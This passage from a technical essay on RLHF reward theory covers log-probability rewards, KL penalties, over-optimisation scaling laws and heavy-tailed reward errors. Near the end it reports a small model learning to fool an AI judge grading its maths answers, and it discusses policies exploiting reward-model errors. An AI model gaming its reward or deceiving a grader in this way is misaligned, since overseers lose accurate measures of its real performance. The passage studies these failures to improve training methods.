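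The reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. With a system prompt for academic users, the same model picked the preferred answer 76.9% of the time on academic data but only 52.6% on entertainment data. The log-probability therefore measures how well an answer fits its context, and a developer can change the reward by changing that context.

Li, Xu and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own log-probabilities as a reward for training the same model on maths problems. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They also proved an upper limit on the trained model's distance from the expert that grows in proportion to the length of the answer, whereas the limit for the original model grows with the square of the length. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a better model.

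The gain may simply come from making the model's most probable answers even more likely. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.01. If the penalty was towards the original model, the optimum of the stated objective is the original distribution raised to the power 101 and rescaled. A model at that optimum would almost always give its most probable answer. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves towards it. This helps in maths if the model's most likely solution is right more often than a random sample. A useful comparison would be the original model with decoding that searches for highly probable whole answers.

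Li, Xu and colleagues point out that repeating the procedure should not help, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward it came from. They also warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit patterns in its training data.

### Why the most probable text is often trivial

Sharpening is less useful when there are many good answers. Suppose the reward for each answer in the running example is log π_ref. The expert that π_ref copies earns −1.030 on average. A policy that always gives A, the answer people like least, earns −0.693, so it beats the expert by this measure.

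Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found a similar problem when they trained models for creative and professional writing. For a fixed context, the expected log-probability is

Σ π(a|s) log π_s(a|s)

where π_s is the model after fine-tuning on good writing. This sum is linear in the new policy π, so without a penalty or entropy bonus the best policy puts all its probability on the most likely token. In practice, the text became more formulaic and less varied, which they call triviality bias.

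In one test, three language models picked out exceptionally good sentences. These sentences had an average log-probability reward of −1.11, compared with −1.08 for ordinary sentences, so the reward slightly favoured the ordinary ones.

Their correction adds a second term:

r(a|s) = log π_s(a|s) + k (1 − π_s(a|s))^λ log( π_s(a|s) / π_b(a|s) )

Here π_b is the same model before fine-tuning, k sets the size of the correction, and λ sets how quickly the correction shrinks for tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives high probability. The log-ratio rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. The factor in front, called a gate, removes most of this reward when a token is almost certain.

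The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long-form writing and on the literature and arts part of another benchmark, both scored by a language model.

| Training | Long-form writing | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.1 | 63.1 |
| SFT, then log π_s | 84.5 | 64.6 |
| SFT, then the corrected reward | 86.3 | 67.8 |
| Corrected reward without the gate | 81.5 | 62.7 |
| Gated log-ratio alone | 76.2 | 60.1 |

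Log-probability was still a useful reward on average, though it made the writing less varied. It also made some results worse. For DeepWriter-8B, a model already specialised in writing, it lowered the literature score from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2. The correction also helped in maths, where Qwen's average was 44.1 after SFT, 48.9 with log-probability and 50.2 with the corrected reward.

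Some of these gains came from the dataset's reference answers rather than the model's own judgements. Wang and colleagues added the reference answer to each group of sampled answers, so reinforcement learning also drew on good examples that SFT had not used. Removing the reference answers lowered the long-form score only slightly, to 85.7.

### What subtracting a second log-probability does

A difference of two log-probabilities has two advantages over a single log-probability as a reward. The simpler one is that longer answers don't automatically score worse. A single log-probability is never positive, so every extra token lowers an answer's total. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token answer scores −2.2 and a 100-token answer scores −22.3. The difference, or log-ratio, can be positive or negative, so extra tokens can raise the total as well as lower it.

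Subtracting the original model's log-probabilities also removes the tendencies it shares with the fine-tuned model. Ordinary phrases are likely both before and after fine-tuning, so the log-ratio gives them little reward. DPO's implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability for the same reason.

In the running example, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 to A, B and C halfway through fine-tuning, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at the end. We then train the final model on each kind of reward, with β = 1 and a KL penalty towards the final model.

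| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| End of fine-tuning | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| After training on log π_final | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| After training on log π_final − log π_half | 0.399 | 0.345 | 0.256 |

Training on the log-probability alone makes A more likely than it was halfway through fine-tuning, which undoes some of what the policy learned from the demonstrations. Training on the log-ratio continues the change that fine-tuning began, which helps only if that change was an improvement. If the policy mostly memorised quirks of the demonstrations in the second half of fine-tuning, training on the log-ratio will amplify them.

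Dense-Path REINFORCE worked best with a checkpoint near the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that an earlier checkpoint makes the rewards larger and noisier, while a later one is so close to the final model that it leaves little signal.

The two sets of experiments seem to disagree about which half of the reward is essential. In Dense-Path REINFORCE, the log-ratio worked and the log-probability alone made models worse. In the writing experiments, the log-probability worked and the gated log-ratio alone was worse than SFT. Three differences in method could explain this:

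- Wang and colleagues averaged the reward over the length of each answer, which removes the advantage of short answers. Li and colleagues added it up.
- Wang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the model before any fine-tuning, which is further away than a halfway checkpoint.
- The gate leaves almost no reward for the predictable tokens that hold a sentence together.

The last two can combine badly. With λ = 1, raising a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.95 gives a gated reward of only 0.02, while raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives 4.6. Training a policy on this reward alone therefore strongly favours strange text.

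### Does the KL penalty improve quality?

The reward view also implies that if log π_ref contains information about quality, then in ordinary RLHF a policy trained with a KL penalty should be better than one trained without it that has moved equally far from the reference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested something close to this. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised GPT-3 policies against a smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

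gold score = d (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

where the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a developer who trains past that point makes the model worse.

Changing the strength of the penalty did not change this curve. At a given KL divergence, the policy trained with a penalty earned a higher score from the smaller reward model, as expected from the formula for π*, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much like stopping training early.

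This is fairly direct, though not conclusive, evidence against the idea that the penalty adds useful information. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They also used a reward model as the judge, and its scores might not reflect the losses in coherence that the penalty is meant to prevent.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used to describe it with separate reward models also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not help and may have made over-optimisation worse.

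Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average improvement is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part is the square-root growth seen earlier for normally distributed rewards. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normally distributed rewards grows only as √(2 log n). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, there is no point in raising the limit beyond about 13.3, and doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to it.

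The proof assumes that log π_ref carries no information about which answers are better. The resulting law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. This fit does not confirm the assumption, because the experiments measured improvement over the reference policy's own average. A reference policy's samples could be far better than random text even if its log-probabilities were no help in ranking them.

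*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, points out that when the reference policy gives two outputs equal probability, which one the trained policy favours depends only on the learned reward. The penalty can therefore stop a policy from producing gibberish that scores well, but not from favouring a false statement over a true one that is equally probable under the reference policy.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

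The penalty also fails if a reward model occasionally makes huge mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reference policy produces text that scores above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy produces such text with probability 10/t but otherwise samples like the reference policy. These texts contribute at least 10 to the new policy's average score.

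| t | How often the new policy writes such text | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 4.6 |

In the second row, the new policy almost always gives the same answers as the old one, so their true quality has hardly changed. Yet the measured reward has risen by at least 10, with almost no increase in KL.

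The outcome is much better if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. In that case, a theorem shows that if true quality is unbounded and also light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises the quality of the optimal policy without limit. The reward models the paper tested appeared to have light tails. Even with an automated search for high-scoring text, a policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the theorem may not apply. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case.

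Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence. At order 2 this is

log Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y)

Because π(y) is squared, the penalty is large when a rare answer's probability rises a lot, so the last column of the table doesn't shrink. Limiting this kind of divergence provably also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In experiments with heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than KL did. But under these penalties the optimal policy no longer has the exponential form that the unified theory relies on, so β log(π/π_ref) no longer gives the reward.

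### Training without the penalty

If the penalty mainly protects against a faulty reward, it should become less useful as the reward improves. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one. After the reward model was trained further to score unfamiliar answers conservatively, policies did better without the penalty. If log π_ref had been supplying useful information about quality, removing it should have made the policies worse in both cases.

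Some developers of reasoning models have accordingly dropped the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1 was trained using GRPO with the penalty, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work that drops it as too conservative for long reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that GLM-4.5 and Olmo were also trained without it on tasks with rule-based rewards. Lambert's examples of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 suggest that the practice has continued into 2026.

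Even with a perfect checker, training without a KL penalty could settle on just one of several correct answers. A very weak penalty keeps their relative probabilities the same as under the reference policy, so log π_ref determines the variety and style of correct answers, which the checker doesn't measure.

Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge. In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a small Qwen model learned to fool a larger one marking its maths answers, even though the judge could see the correct answer. True performance collapsed while the gradient of the reward grew sharply.

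They therefore penalised the squared size of this gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the policy causes a large change in reward. This prevented the collapse and worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. Their theory covers continuous actions, not text, and doesn't rule out rewards that are wrong over a broad region. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have disappeared by the next generation of models. But the new penalty doesn't use a reference policy, so its success is hard to explain if protection against reward hacking depends on information in log π_ref.
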